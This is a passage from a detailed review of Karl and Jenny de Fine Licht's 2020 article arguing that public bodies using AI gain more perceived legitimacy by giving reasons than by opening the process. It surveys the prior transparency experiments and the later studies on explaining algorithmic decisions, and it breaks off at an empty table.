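# Karl and Jenny de Fine Licht's "Artificial intelligence, transparency, and public decision-making" (2020)

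## What experiments on open government had found before 2020

"Artificial intelligence, transparency, and public decision-making" is a ten-page article published in *AI & Society* in 2020. In it, Karl de Fine Licht and Jenny de Fine Licht argue that people will more readily accept decisions a public body makes with artificial intelligence if the body gives its reasons than if it opens the whole process, including the code, to public view. They add that opening everything may even reduce support for the body. Karl de Fine Licht is a philosopher who was at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg when the article appeared. Jenny de Fine Licht has a doctorate in political science and is professor of public administration at the University of Gothenburg.

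Many scholars had called for opening the "black box" of AI decision-making, meaning systems whose inner workings outsiders cannot follow. They mostly argued that openness would expose errors and bias, and so make decisions better and fairer. Far fewer had asked whether openness would also make the public more willing to accept the decisions. Karl and Jenny de Fine Licht took up that question without collecting new data. They applied research on open government to AI, including experiments in which Jenny de Fine Licht had used invented stories about school rules, fertility treatment and a library closure. The strength of their argument depends a good deal on what that research found.

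### Perceived legitimacy and how to measure it

Perceived legitimacy is the degree to which people regard a decision or decision-maker as rightful and worth accepting. Normative legitimacy is whether the decision or decision-maker is in fact justified, whatever people think. The two can move in opposite directions. De Fine Licht and Naurin (2010) pointed out in *Open Procedures and public legitimacy* that when openness exposes corruption, it will lower perceived legitimacy, which may be a very good thing from a normative point of view. They also warned against inferring legitimacy from obedience, since people may comply only because they fear getting caught.

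Much of this research concerns procedural fairness, which is how fair people think an authority's decision process was, rather than its outcome. Social psychologists have found since the 1970s that people accept decisions more readily when they think the procedure was fair, even after accounting for what was decided. People value impartiality, respectful treatment and a chance to speak. Openness could therefore raise legitimacy, because it lets people see that a procedure was fair and because many consider openness itself part of fairness.

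Governments acted on this hope before anyone had tested it much. After Danish voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty and French voters nearly did the same, the European Union began publishing ministers' votes, giving wider access to documents and broadcasting meetings on the web. De Fine Licht and Naurin thought it was difficult to say whether this worked, because too many other things affected opinion of the EU at the same time.

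A vignette experiment avoids this problem by giving people different versions of a short story and asking them to rate it. Because researchers assign the versions at random, any difference between the groups that is too large to be chance must come from the text. The drawback is that participants spend a few minutes on an invented decision, usually one with no consequences for them, and researchers don't observe what they would do about a real one.

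### Experiments with human decision-makers

The results of Jenny de Fine Licht's first published experiment, *Do We Really Want to Know?* (2011), went against the reformers' hopes. De Fine Licht and Naurin had described its design and early results in 2010. Ordinary citizens read a newspaper article in which health authorities, short of money, stopped paying for in vitro fertilisation to spend more on psychiatric care for adolescents. In some versions doctors made the decision and in others politicians did, with or without first consulting a panel of citizens. The article's tone also varied from favourable to unfavourable. A control group learned only what the authorities had decided, not how or by whom.

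The control group had the highest trust in health care institutions. Its trust was significantly higher even than that of readers given a favourable account in which citizens had taken part. De Fine Licht and Naurin explained this with Alan Fiske and Philip Tetlock's idea of a taboo trade-off. Some exchanges, such as money against human life, are unavoidable when resources are scarce, but cause moral distress when made explicit. An account of people weighing one group of patients against another makes such a trade-off explicit.

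This is evidence that describing the process can backfire. It is not evidence for giving reasons, because the versions differed in who decided, how they decided, and how the article portrayed this, not in whether the authorities justified themselves. The evidence also comes from a single, rather painful scenario. The paper's subtitle changed from "the negative effect of transparency" in the conference version to "the potentially negative effect" in the published one, which seems about right.

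A study in schools came much closer to the comparison that the 2020 article needs. Jenny de Fine Licht ran it with the political scientists Daniel Naurin, Peter Esaiasson and Mikael Gilljam. Upper secondary students read that representatives of students and teachers had met with the principal to settle rules on mobile phones in classrooms and on formal complaints against teachers. There were five versions:

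- The meeting took place behind closed doors, and the students heard only the decisions.
- The meeting took place behind closed doors, and the representatives afterwards explained their reasons at some length.
- Students could watch the meeting through a web camera, but the story contained nothing of what went on in it.
- Students could watch, and read an extract in which the representatives exchanged arguments about the common interest and acknowledged each other's good points.
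- Students could watch, and read an extract in which the representatives bargained, with demands and threats.

The researchers classified the three web-camera versions as offering both reasons and an open process, so the study compared reasons alone with reasons plus openness.

The students then rated how fair the procedure had been, and gave the closed meeting without reasons the lowest rating. Giving reasons afterwards raised the closed meeting's rating to a level statistically indistinguishable from that of the bare web camera or the bargaining session. Only the respectful debate did better than a closed meeting with reasons. In the working paper, *Does transparency generate legitimacy*, de Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues (2011) concluded that decision-makers can significantly improve their legitimacy just by carefully explaining afterwards what they decided in private. The journal version,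 *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy* (de Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues, 2014), has the same finding.

The web camera on its own is perhaps the closest equivalent in these experiments to published source code, because people know they could look but have not done so. It did better than giving people no information, but not measurably better than giving them an explanation.

These findings support only limited conclusions. A difference that fails to reach statistical significance does not prove that two procedures are equally good. The respectful debate beat the closed meeting with reasons and the bargaining did not, but the 2010 account of the results lists no significant difference between the debate and the bargaining when compared directly. The students were rating the procedure, which is not the same as accepting the new rule about their phones. An open meeting got the best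 result, which suggests that an authority that argues well in private still loses something by keeping the meeting closed.

Jenny de Fine Licht (2013) ran an experiment with 1,099 participants, reported in *Transparency actually*, that separated how open a political decision process was from how open people believed it to be. Those who believed it was open thought it fairer and were more willing to accept the decision. But their belief came largely from cues, such as a statement by an outside source, rather than from how open the process actually was. She found no direct effect of actual openness on acceptance, and concluded that transparency reforms are a poor tool for changing what people accept.

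That result is awkward for any claim about how real transparency affects legitimacy, and the 2020 article's reference list does not include the study. Part of the finding would have helped the de Fine Lichts: if actual openness does nothing directly for acceptance, a public body has little to gain by publishing its code. But giving reasons may do nothing directly for acceptance either. *Transparency actually* gives no ground for assuming that a body which really explains itself will do better than one which merely has a reputation for doing so. De Fine Licht and Naurin had already noted in 2010 that an impression of openness would be enough to make a procedure seem more just. They gave an example of how such an impression can differ from reality. After television cameras came into the meetings of EU ministers, the European commissioner Margot Wallström remarked that "we are gaining weight",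 because long private lunches now preceded the meetings.

The positive half of the finding also calls for caution because experimenters can randomly assign cues but not beliefs. People who already trust an authority may be more likely both to think it open and to accept its decisions. If so, their belief in its openness need not be the cause of their acceptance.

Jenny de Fine Licht returned to the taboo trade-off in *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects* (2014), where she compared a routine decision with one that touched on life and death. She gave 1,032 participants a decision about either culture and leisure or traffic safety. According to GovLoop's *Does Transparency Lead to Legitimacy and Trust*, a summary for people who work in government, the first was to close a library to fund a non-profit organisation, and the second was to build pedestrian crossings instead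 of traffic barriers. Openness ranged from none, through reasons given afterwards, to a fully open process. Participants rated the fairness of the decision-making and said whether they would accept the decision or protest.

When the process was fully open, people accepted the library closure even if they disagreed with it, but they were more willing to protest the traffic decision. They were less inclined to protest when the decision-makers only gave their reasons afterwards. De Fine Licht concluded that openness can raise acceptance but does less for decisions that involve human life and well-being, and that giving reasons can bring the benefits of openness without the potential drawbacks. The experiment directly supports the later article and had a decent sample size. However, it used only one story for each policy area, and a library and a traffic barrier differ in more ways than the risk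 to life. GovLoop also reports her view that some transparency is always better than none, which is hard to reconcile with the control group's results in the health care study.

Jenny de Fine Licht's doctoral dissertation, *Magic Wand or Pandoras Box* (2014), brought together five such experiments. She found that transparency can raise perceived legitimacy, though in a more complicated way than people often presume, and that it can lower legitimacy when life and death are at stake. She also found that a limited kind of transparency, mainly justifications, can be as good as more demanding kinds or better. The 2020 article's main claim applies this last finding to AI.

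Other researchers had mixed results too. The 2020 article cites an experiment on transparency, knowledge and trust in government, published by Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen in 2012, as evidence that more openness does not reliably produce trust. A related online experiment he ran with Albert Meijer, quoted by a reader below GovLoop's summary, suggests one reason why. People who already knew a lot about the subject hardly changed their minds. People inclined to trust government thought less of its competence after seeing a website with little usable information, while distrustful people who knew little thought better of its intentions after seeing a more usable site. An average across all participants would hide most of these differences. In the 2019 master's thesis *Do We Really Care Who Opened the Door*, Mackeviciute reviewed the field and found studies with positive effects, no effect and negative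 effects.

Of this work on open government, the text of the 2020 article cites only Grimmelikhuijsen's experiment and the one on policy areas. The reference list includes the school study, but the text never cites it, which is odd because the study tested reasons against openness so directly. The health care study and the dissertation appear in neither the text nor the reference list.

### Explanations of algorithmic decisions

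Every decision-maker in these stories was human: doctors, politicians, teachers, students. The article does cite one set of experiments in which a computer decides. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *‘It’s Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage’*, asked people in Britain to judge automated decisions that had gone against somebody, such as a refused loan or a missed promotion. One invented driver, Sarah, fails to qualify for the cheapest car insurance. The explanation that follows came in one of four styles:

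| Style | What the explanation contains |
|---|---|
| Input influence | How strongly each fact about Sarah counted for or against her |
| Sensitivity | What would have had to be different, for example less driving at night |
| Case-based | A similar past customer, who went on to have an accident |
| Demographic | The share of people like her who qualified |

The researchers first interviewed 19 people in a laboratory, then ran two studies online. In the larger one, they split 325 participants into five groups of 65. Four groups each saw a single style of explanation repeatedly, and the fifth saw no explanation. The style made little difference, except to how fair people found the process in the loan cases (p = 0.046) and how appropriate they found the factors behind the decision (p = 0.001). In the smaller study, 65 participants saw all four styles side by side, as if four lenders or insurers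 had each turned the same person down. The style changed how fair they found the process for loans (p < 0.001) and for insurance (p = 0.004), and the comparison with a past customer consistently did worse than the sensitivity style.

In a footnote, "Artificial intelligence, transparency, and public decision-making" states that perceptions in this study "did not vary between the explanations". That is roughly true of the larger experiment but wrong about the smaller one. The mistake probably weakens the article's argument little, since a citizen usually deals with one agency that explains itself in one way, and the larger experiment matches that situation more closely. The article adds that the point is irrelevant to its argument, which concerns the difference between a justification and an outcome alone, not between one explanation and another.

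Binns and colleagues included a group that saw no explanation, but the tests they report compare only the four explanation styles with one another. The study therefore does not help the article, which needed to know whether giving an explanation makes an algorithm's decision more acceptable than giving none.

The study offers some reason to think that findings about human officials carry over to decisions made by computers. People who said they understood how the computer had decided also tended to find the process fair (a correlation of 0.40), and those who found the process fair tended to think the outcome deserved (0.69). Earlier research on human decisions had found similar links. The interviews are less encouraging, because several participants objected to any judgement of a person by statistics about other people. One of them supplied the paper's title. A clear explanation does not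 remove that objection and may well prompt it.

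## The 2020 article: its framework and its argument

Under Karl and Jenny de Fine Licht's definition, an organisation becomes more transparent when one actor (A) makes its workings or performance (B) available to another actor (C) by some means (M). In their example, a government publishes the source code of an algorithm used in parole hearings to predict which prisoners will reoffend. The government is A, the code is B, the public is C, and M could be a website. They use "AI" to mean predictive analytics and machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in past data.

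### Three kinds of transparency

Following the political scientist Jane Mansbridge, Karl and Jenny de Fine Licht distinguish three things that a public body can disclose. The first is the decision itself. Transparency in rationale adds the reasons for the decision and who is accountable for it. Transparency in process lets the public see how the body reached the decision, including its deliberations, data and code. They call transparency in both rationale and process "full transparency."

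They illustrate the difference with a sketch from the British television comedy *Little Britain*. An official types a claimant's details into a computer, looks at the screen and says, "Computer says no." The claimant learns only the decision. They then imagine the official turning the screen round to show a decision forest, a model that combines the results of many branching series of questions. The claimant can now see the whole process, but the scene is even more absurd. They conclude that the important question is which kind of transparency to offer, rather than whether to offer any.

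The sketch works well as an argument against publishing code instead of reasons, but not against full transparency, under which the claimant would get both. It also fits badly with the de Fine Lichts' view that the three kinds of transparency are degrees of one thing, which they base on the difficulty of presenting a process without the reasons behind it. That is difficult with a filmed committee meeting, but a decision forest on a screen shows the process without any reasons. They need to show that a body which has already explained its decision gains nothing, or loses something, by opening the process as well. Publishing code that the public cannot read may add little, but that alone does not make publishing it harmful.

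The line between rationale and process is also not firm. In 2010, de Fine Licht and Naurin defined transparency in rationale as publishing the decision and the facts and reasons behind it, while keeping the deliberations secret. The 2020 definition is looser and may also cover a narrative of how the decision came about. This is sensible, since a good explanation usually includes some account of what the body did, but it makes the evidence harder to classify. In the health care experiment, readers' trust was lower when newspaper articles described who had decided and how. That result is evidence against openness about process under the 2010 definition, but the articles also look rather like the narrative explanations that the 2020 definition allows.

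Mansbridge herself preferred reasons over process on the condition that representatives already share voters' aims and have a verifiable reputation for honesty and competence. In *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation* (2008), she argued that voters can spend little effort monitoring such representatives. In a lecture on the same model, she compared them to US Supreme Court judges, who deliberate in confidence and then publish reasoned opinions. The de Fine Lichts adopt her distinction between reasons and process without this condition, but an agency that has just begun using an algorithm may not have earned such a reputation.

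### Three phases of decision-making

To show how much full transparency would involve, Karl and Jenny de Fine Licht divide the work into three phases. In the goal-setting phase, decision-makers choose the AI's aims, how much each counts, and which data it may use. A city might want an AI to decide which buildings to renovate first, based on how long each has waited and where the money would achieve the most. Those aims can conflict. A council can normally promise to consider both need and cost without saying how much each counts, but to program the AI, somebody has to give each a numerical weight in advance. The authors therefore regard many of these choices as highly political.

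In the coding phase, programmers build and test the system. They select and clean the training data (the past cases the system learns from), and the people involved discuss how accurate it should be and how far its accuracy may differ between groups. Few politicians can check this work for themselves. In the implementation phase, the AI makes decisions, or an official makes them on its recommendation, which the de Fine Lichts consider more plausible. Experience with the system then informs the earlier phases. Officials may discover that the system discriminates, or politicians may change its goals once they see what achieving them would involve.

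| Phase | What an open process would publish | What the authors want explained |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-setting | Deliberations about goals and priorities | Why the body chose these goals and priorities |
| Coding | Programmers' deliberations, training data and test data | Why the system works as it does |
| Implementation | Source code and records of how officials use the system | Why the AI reached this result, who is accountable and where to appeal |

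The division is useful because debate about transparent AI usually concerns the last phase. Someone whose building stays at the bottom of the list may object more to the goals the council set than to the calculation. But the division also shows a difficulty with giving reasons. To explain a weight honestly, the council may have to state how much safety it gave up to save money, which makes a taboo trade-off explicit.

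### Whether officials behave better when watched

Karl and Jenny de Fine Licht acknowledged that others, including Reuben Binns, had already recommended justifications, but they presented their argument that justifications produce perceived legitimacy as new. They also thought supporters of full transparency had not yet made their best case, so they set out four arguments on the supporters' behalf and answered each.

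One argument for full transparency is that people who know the public can see them will work for the public good rather than for themselves. This should apply to politicians in a televised meeting and to programmers whose code anyone can inspect. Karl and Jenny de Fine Licht reply that the public can only check code it understands. Agencies would need much simpler code, which people could game more easily and which would give companies less reason to innovate. Decisions would get worse, and this would reduce legitimacy. One of their sources, de Laat's *Algorithmic decision-making based on machine learning from big data* (2018), examines gaming alongside other objections to full disclosure, such as the loss of privacy when datasets become public.

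For the two earlier phases, Karl and Jenny de Fine Licht rely on research about meetings. People find it hard to change their minds, dissent, or ask questions that sound stupid in front of an audience, and politicians discussing an algorithm will need to ask many such questions. They may also care more about avoiding blame or showing loyalty to their supporters than about fixing the problem, which can delay a decision while a fast-working system continues to do damage.

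Having to give reasons afterwards should discipline officials without putting them in front of an audience. The de Fine Lichts quote John Stuart Mill's remark that someone who must account for an action has to decide beforehand what to say. Political scientists had already made this case for legislatures. Martin, Ferejohn and colleagues noted that giving reasons can often bring the same benefits as letting an audience into the negotiating room, without harming the negotiations. They wrote this in *Conditions for Successful Negotiation*, a chapter of a 2013 report for the American Political Science Association.

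Some evidence supports the claim about audiences. In *Backstage behaviour* (2007), Naurin compared business lobbyists in more and less open settings in Sweden and the European Union. His results supported the view in negotiation theory that openness can hinder problem-solving and push groups further apart. Industry lobbyists tended to stress their own group's interests more strongly in public than in private, as Naurin had also reported in *Public deliberation* (2006), a plan for further research.

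The claim about code is less convincing. Reasons can also help people game a system, perhaps more than code would, because people can read in plain words what to change. Karl and Jenny de Fine Licht also assume that the public will notice when decisions get better or worse, but someone who deals with an agency once every few years may have no way to tell.

### Understanding and control

Full transparency might also help people understand decisions, and so trust those who make them. Karl and Jenny de Fine Licht reply that it would cause information overload. Minutes, datasets and code would make it hard to find the few facts people need, whereas a short justification is easy to find and follow. They are surely right about the documents, but their objection is mainly to how the information is presented. A public body could publish a one-page explanation with the full records attached, and most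 readers would stop after the first page. They do not discuss this option.

A shorter text does not guarantee readers either. In *The Opacity of Transparency* (2005), the legal scholar Mark Fenster criticised the assumption that releasing information will produce an informed and engaged public. He was writing about open government laws, but people can ignore a paragraph of reasons nearly as easily as a database.

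The argument about control treats the public as a principal, the economists' term for someone who delegates a task, and the government as the agent who carries it out. The government knows far more than the public about its own actions. Openness narrows that gap, so the public can give new instructions or vote the government out, and should feel safer about leaving decisions to the government.

The de Fine Lichts doubt that people would feel this way. Some would suspect that the published code hid the "real code" or contained a back door. The de Fine Lichts connect this suspicion with what Fenster called the myth of hidden politics, the belief that the true decisions happen out of sight. Others would look at the code, fail to follow it, and feel less in control than before. A footnote compares them to patients who try to lose weight with medical help, fail, and no longer believe they could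 do it if they only applied themselves.

With a justification, by contrast, the public learns what the decision is, what its grounds are and whom to hold responsible. The de Fine Lichts borrow Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz's 1984 distinction between police-patrol and fire-alarm oversight. A police patrol looks for trouble all the time, while a fire alarm lets people get on with their lives until something is obviously wrong. Most citizens take little interest in politics, so the de Fine Lichts expect them to prefer fire-alarm oversight.

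The case for reasons alone looks weakest here. Anyone who thinks that published code is a decoy is unlikely to be reassured by a closed meeting followed by a statement. Somebody also has to notice a problem before they can raise the alarm. Each rejected applicant sees only one explanation, which may be reasonable even when the fault lies in a pattern across thousands of cases. For instance, the system might reject people from one district twice as often as equally good applicants from another.

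Jenny de Fine Licht co-wrote the most direct objection herself. In 2010, she and Naurin argued that this gain in confidence comes mainly from openness about process, because a rational citizen can always dismiss reasons given afterwards as "cheap talk". The 2020 article doesn't reply to this. De Fine Licht and Naurin also warned that information can leave people feeling more powerless if they have no real means of acting on it. A clear explanation may only make it more obvious that an appeal leads nowhere. The 2020 argument does allow for this problem, since it applies only where there are sufficient mechanisms of accountability.

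### Openness as a form of fairness

People may also think openness is fair in itself, whatever it reveals. Someone who cannot follow a neural network might still appreciate that the government has hidden nothing. Karl and Jenny de Fine Licht accept that this is intuitive, but they point to experiments in which openness did not reliably increase trust or acceptance. They think this is because openness shows people how officials really make decisions. Officials seldom identify a problem, collect all the information and weigh every alternative, and more often do what the political scientist Charles Lindblom called "muddling through".

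A practice can disappoint the public without being bad. De Fine Licht and Naurin retold the story of a British proposal to put cameras in operating theatres. Surgeons feared that people would lose faith in their work if they saw that operations often took place in a relaxed atmosphere, with heavy rock music playing. An outsider might think this careless, but it may help the surgeons concentrate for eight hours or more.

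The authors suggest that giving reasons shows respect for the people a decision affects and leads them to think better of the officials' motives. Reasons may also help those who lose to accept the decision and move on. But while careful reasons can make people feel respected, people also need to know what the procedure was to judge whether it was fair. The success of the open, respectful debate in the school experiment fits this.

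### The example of a refused loan

Karl and Jenny de Fine Licht give one example of the kind of explanation they want from an AI. It concerns a bank, although their main subject is government. They use letters for the amounts and percentages, so the figures here are invented. A customer asks for a loan of €20,000. The AI reports that a loan of this size requires €5,000 in collateral, meaning property that the bank can take if she doesn't repay, because 30% of past borrowers with less than that defaulted. She has €4,900, so she cannot have the loan. If she thinks this is unfair, she can put her case to the clerk, who starts an appeal.

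The explanation contains a rule (€5,000), a fact about the applicant (€4,900) and a route of appeal. It also implies a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what would have had to be different for the decision to change. In this case, she would have got the loan with another €100. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) gave a similar example, in which a bank rejects an applicant who has an income of £30,000 but would have got the loan with £45,000. They wanted such statements to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time.

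This is much better than "Computer says no", but the 30% justifies less than it seems to. Suppose that half of those past borrowers had less than €2,500 in collateral and 48% of them defaulted, while only 12% of the other half did. The overall default rate is still 30%, but the customer learns very little from it about people with €4,900 in collateral.

The example also suits a simple threshold better than the complex models that prompted worries about black boxes. If a model weighs 300 facts together, €5,000 may be enough for an applicant who has had the same job for ten years but too little for one who has just changed jobs, so the bank has no single rule to state. It can still give a counterfactual, because the method of Wachter and colleagues looks for the smallest change in a person's data that would bring the desired result. The applicant doesn't need to understand the model's internal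 logic to use the counterfactual.

There may be several such changes, though. The customer might have succeeded with €900 more in collateral, or with two more years in her job, and somebody has to choose which to mention. Wachter and colleagues acknowledged that a single counterfactual may involve a fact the person cannot change even when she could change another, and proposed giving several. But however many counterfactuals she received, she would not learn from them why two years in a job ought to matter. Counterfactuals explain how the result depends on the facts without justifying it, and the de Fine Lichts often treat explanation and justification as the same thing.

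### Window-dressing

Karl and Jenny de Fine Licht themselves raise what they call an obvious objection. If officials only have to publish reasons, they can decide on one ground and afterwards construct a better-looking one. The public could detect this window-dressing only with access to the decision-making process.

The de Fine Lichts base their answer on Naurin's research on lobbyists in the European Union. Even behind closed doors, business lobbyists must "get dressed for politics" and present serious arguments, though they are the people one would most expect to behave quite differently in private. The de Fine Lichts infer that requiring officials to give reasons has a good chance of reminding them that they serve the public.

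In *Deliberation behind closed doors*, Naurin (2007) drew on scenario-based interviews with lobbying consultants in Brussels and Stockholm and on previously confidential lobbying letters. He found that business lobbyists adapt to the norms of politics in private. But a lobbyist in a private meeting still has to persuade an official, and would not succeed by explaining that a law would be good for profits, whereas an agency choosing a dataset may have nobody to persuade. The study also examined the arguments lobbyists use, which may not reflect their motives, so it cannot show that anyone's stated reasons are the real ones. Naurin thought it unclear whether his findings applied to other political actors, and pointed out that lobbyists' encounters with officials are not real decision-making situations.

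The answer is also in tension with the de Fine Lichts' defence of closed meetings. They expect people without an audience to admit ignorance, change sides and stop posturing, but the answer requires the same people to behave in private much as they would in public. Both could be true if privacy makes officials franker without making them more selfish, but research on lobbyists does not establish that.

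De Fine Licht and Naurin had discussed what may be a better answer in 2010. Reasons can bind the people who give them, even when they are insincere. After the fall of the Berlin Wall, older EU members made grand statements about the close affinity between Eastern and Western Europe. About ten years later, some of them were reluctant to admit the eastern countries, but according to Frank Schimmelfennig, they had to agree or look like hypocrites. Likewise, an agency that cites a rule to justify one refusal would find it awkward to ignore that rule in the next case, as long as somebody can compare the two.

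### Limits and further research

The authors object only to opening the process to the general public for the sake of perceived legitimacy. They support access for auditors, researchers and others who can decipher algorithms, and see good reasons to give it to the decision-makers themselves, because both may improve decisions and so increase legitimacy. This concession addresses several difficulties with their argument. Auditors can compare thousands of cases and check the stated reasons against the records. De Fine Licht and Naurin had also noted that information from a third party is more reliable than what officials release about themselves. But someone has to choose the auditors, whereas any competent critic can examine published code, including critics the agency would never have invited.

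The authors recommend reasons as a default, not as a rule for every case, and acknowledge that their analysis rests on "a considerable number of assumptions and guesses". They ask for four kinds of further work:

- An analysis of which reasons a government in a democracy may properly use to justify its decisions in public.
- Experiments on how to design and present justifications that people will accept. The authors cite the political scientist Kathleen McGraw and colleagues, who argued in 1995 that an explanation has its intended effect only if it reaches its audience and the audience pays attention, understands it and accepts it as legitimate.
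- A theory, grounded in evidence, of how a policy of giving reasons could satisfy the demand for public insight and still let officials work efficiently.
- Studies of whether people judge decisions and the reasons for them differently when they come from an AI rather than a human being.

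## Experiments since 2020 on explaining AI decisions

Karl and Jenny de Fine Licht had very few experiments to draw on when they wrote about how people judge AI's decisions and reasons. Researchers have since run many more, and one team directly tested the article's distinction between process and rationale. The results support giving reasons much more clearly than they support keeping the process closed.

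### Access to the algorithm or an explanation of its result

In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023), Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen distinguished two meanings of algorithmic transparency. Accessibility is whether outsiders can inspect the algorithm, and explainability is whether people learn why it reached its result. These correspond roughly to process and rationale in the 2020 article. He tested both in two hypothetical cases: a refused visa application, where officials have little discretion, and a suspicion of welfare fraud, where they have a lot.

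Explainability had a larger effect on trust than accessibility, and part of the effect extended to trust in the human decision-maker. However, the effects were not robust across the two cases. Grimmelikhuijsen concluded that accessibility is not enough to foster trust. This conclusion fits the de Fine Lichts' preference for giving reasons, but is weaker than their suggestion that opening the process may reduce support.

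Fang, Zhou and Chen (2025), in *A Replication of Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, repeated the experiment in China. Explainability again raised trust, but this time accessibility mattered too, and transparency had larger effects where officials had more discretion. A single replication can't show whether the difference comes from the country, the sample or the wording. The result may not be much of a problem for the de Fine Lichts' argument, because they support access for auditors and researchers. People who read that outsiders can inspect an algorithm may feel reassured because an expert could do it, even if they don't want to read the code themselves.

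The de Fine Lichts also wanted public bodies to name who is accountable for a decision, a factor that experiments on explanations usually leave out. Li and Sun (2025), in *Is Algorithmic Accessibility Sufficient?*, varied accessibility and accountability in two survey experiments. Accountability influenced trust in both the algorithm and the officials more than accessibility did, though its effect on trust in the algorithm depended on how risky the decision was.

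Esther Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues came closest to testing the 2020 article's main comparison. The Dutch police use an algorithm to assess reports of online trade fraud, such as fake web shops. For *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2024), the team built a mock version and asked 717 people to report a fraud through it. Everyone saw the same recommendation and then decided whether to file the report. The explanations they tested covered how the algorithm worked, why it had made this recommendation, or both.

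*Trust in algorithmic recommendations*, a 2021 conference abstract by Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, cited the 2020 article for the distinction it tested between types of explanation. Any explanation raised trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation, with limited variation between the types. An earlier account, Utrecht University's *Increasing trust in the police*, was more favourable to the article. It reported that a justification raised trust substantially while a description of the procedure raised it only a little, a ranking the published abstract does not repeat. It also said that the police had asked Nieuwenhuizen to put her recommendations into practice.

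If the types really differ so little, adding information about the process neither harms a good explanation nor improves it much. That would count against the de Fine Lichts' prediction that it does harm. But a short description of a procedure is a very limited form of transparency, and participants in the experiment didn't have to work through minutes, datasets or source code.

A second experiment with 1,005 people added instructions on how to get the result they wanted from the service. According to the conference abstract, the instructions had a limited but real effect on trust.

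Explanations may have less effect on officials who work with an algorithm. In *Just Like I Thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a mock predictive policing system and found that explanations had no effect on their trust. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition. The de Fine Lichts thought it more plausible that AI would advise officials than replace them. When AI advises an official, an explanation that satisfies the citizen may not have influenced the official.

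### Five versions of a refusal letter

Giving a reason can mean anything from citing a regulation to discussing the facts of a case. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, compared several possibilities in an online experiment with 4,250 people in Germany. Each participant read about three people dealing with public authorities:

- An asylum seeker from Afghanistan wants to move from a reception centre in Cologne to one in Hamburg, to be closer to his sister.
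- A mother, Ms L, applies for a bilingual daycare place within walking distance of home for her three-year-old daughter.
- A graduate in business psychology applies for a master's programme in psychology.

For some participants, a human signature showed that an official had made the decision. For others, the notice had no signature and stated that the decision was entirely automated. The researchers also randomly assigned each participant one of five kinds of reasoning. All five letters to Ms L refuse her a place, and they differ only in what follows:

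| Version | What the letter adds to the refusal |
|---|---|
| No reasons | Nothing |
| Empty reference | The authority allocates places under the "applicable regulations" |
| Abstract rule | Allocation depends on capacity at the chosen centres, so that children get care close to home when they need it |
| Counterfactual | The abstract rule, and the information that she could have received an offer if she had considered bilingual centres further away |
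| Causal | The abstract rule, and the information that the bilingual centres she chose have no free places |

Participants rated the fairness of the decision and the treatment of the applicant on scales from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the two ratings. Across the three scenarios, each kind of reason raised the average by this many points compared with no reasons:

| Kind of reason | Human decision | Automated decision |
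|---|---|---|
| Empty reference | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Abstract rule | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Counterfactual | 0.74 | 1.10 |
| Causal | 0.82 | 1.22 |

Participants rated human decisions as fairer than automated ones overall. The gap was more than 0.47 points when the letter gave no reasons, an empty reference or only a rule. It fell to 0.21 with a counterfactual explanation and 0.17 with a causal one, because reasons about the individual case helped automated decisions more than human ones. Henning and Langenbach have since published a revised version in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies*, and its abstract reports the same pattern.

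This experiment is the best evidence for the positive half of the 2020 article's argument. It had a large sample, used decisions that German public bodies really make, and compared giving reasons with giving none, a comparison missing from the results Binns and colleagues reported. But no version made the decision process visible, so the experiment cannot show that reasons work better than openness, or that openness does harm.

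The empty reference achieved nearly half the gain of a causal explanation when a human had decided, and about a quarter when a computer had. People evidently reward the presence of a reason as well as its content, which is uncomfortable given the de Fine Lichts' worry about window-dressing. Even with the causal letter, Ms L learns only that her chosen centres are full, not who got the places or why those families came before hers.

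The results also varied with the type of decision. In the daycare case, the causal letter did significantly better than the counterfactual one, perhaps because advice to look further away doesn't help a mother who asked for a place within walking distance. In the university case, when a human had decided, reasons about the individual did no better than the empty reference, and the abstract rule did worse. That rule was much longer than those in the other two cases. Henning and Langenbach suggested that information overload might partly explain this, but noted that the cases also differed in other ways.

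They also chose decisions with clear criteria that led directly to the result, and wrote reasons that either an official or a computer could have given. They did not establish how such reasons would work for decisions that involve discretion or rest on correlations. The de Fine Lichts' example of a refused loan has the same limitation.

General information about a system seems to have less effect than reasons for a particular decision. In *Explaining Algorithms*, Boulu-Reshef and Louafi (2026) surveyed nationally representative samples in France, Germany and Italy about six algorithmic systems in fields such as health, employment and public services. Adding a non-technical explanation to a neutral description made people modestly more willing to delegate decisions to the systems, but privacy concerns remained. In Belgium, Kleizen and colleagues found in 2023 that general information about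 ethical AI had little effect on trust or policy support, according to the review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025). Existing trust in government and privacy concerns were better predictors.

An agency can also narrow the gap in perceived fairness between human and automated decisions by adding human review, without explaining the decisions. In two experiments with 7,651 participants, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) compared sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who had consulted an algorithm's recommendation. Human review eliminated the gap even when the reviewer's scrutiny was minimal, but only narrowed it among Black liberals. Chen and colleagues warned of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate. A public body that only wanted better fairness ratings might therefore add a nominal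 reviewer instead of explaining its decisions.

### Does more information reduce trust?

One of the de Fine Lichts' main objections to full transparency is that it can overload people with information. In *There Is Not Enough Information*, Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022) varied how much they told participants about refused home loans. They trained a real model on 70% of 480 past applications and showed participants refusals from the other 30%. The model was a random forest, the same type as on the screen in the de Fine Lichts' version of the *Little Britain* sketch, but participants read its explanations in ordinary text.

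The researchers randomly divided 397 people into four groups. One learned only that the company had refused the loan. Another also saw the 11 factors that the model considered, with the applicant's details. A third saw the factors ranked by importance as well, and the last also received three counterfactual explanations. Participants then rated, from 1 to 5, how adequate the information was and how trustworthy the system seemed:

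| Information | Adequacy of information | Trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|
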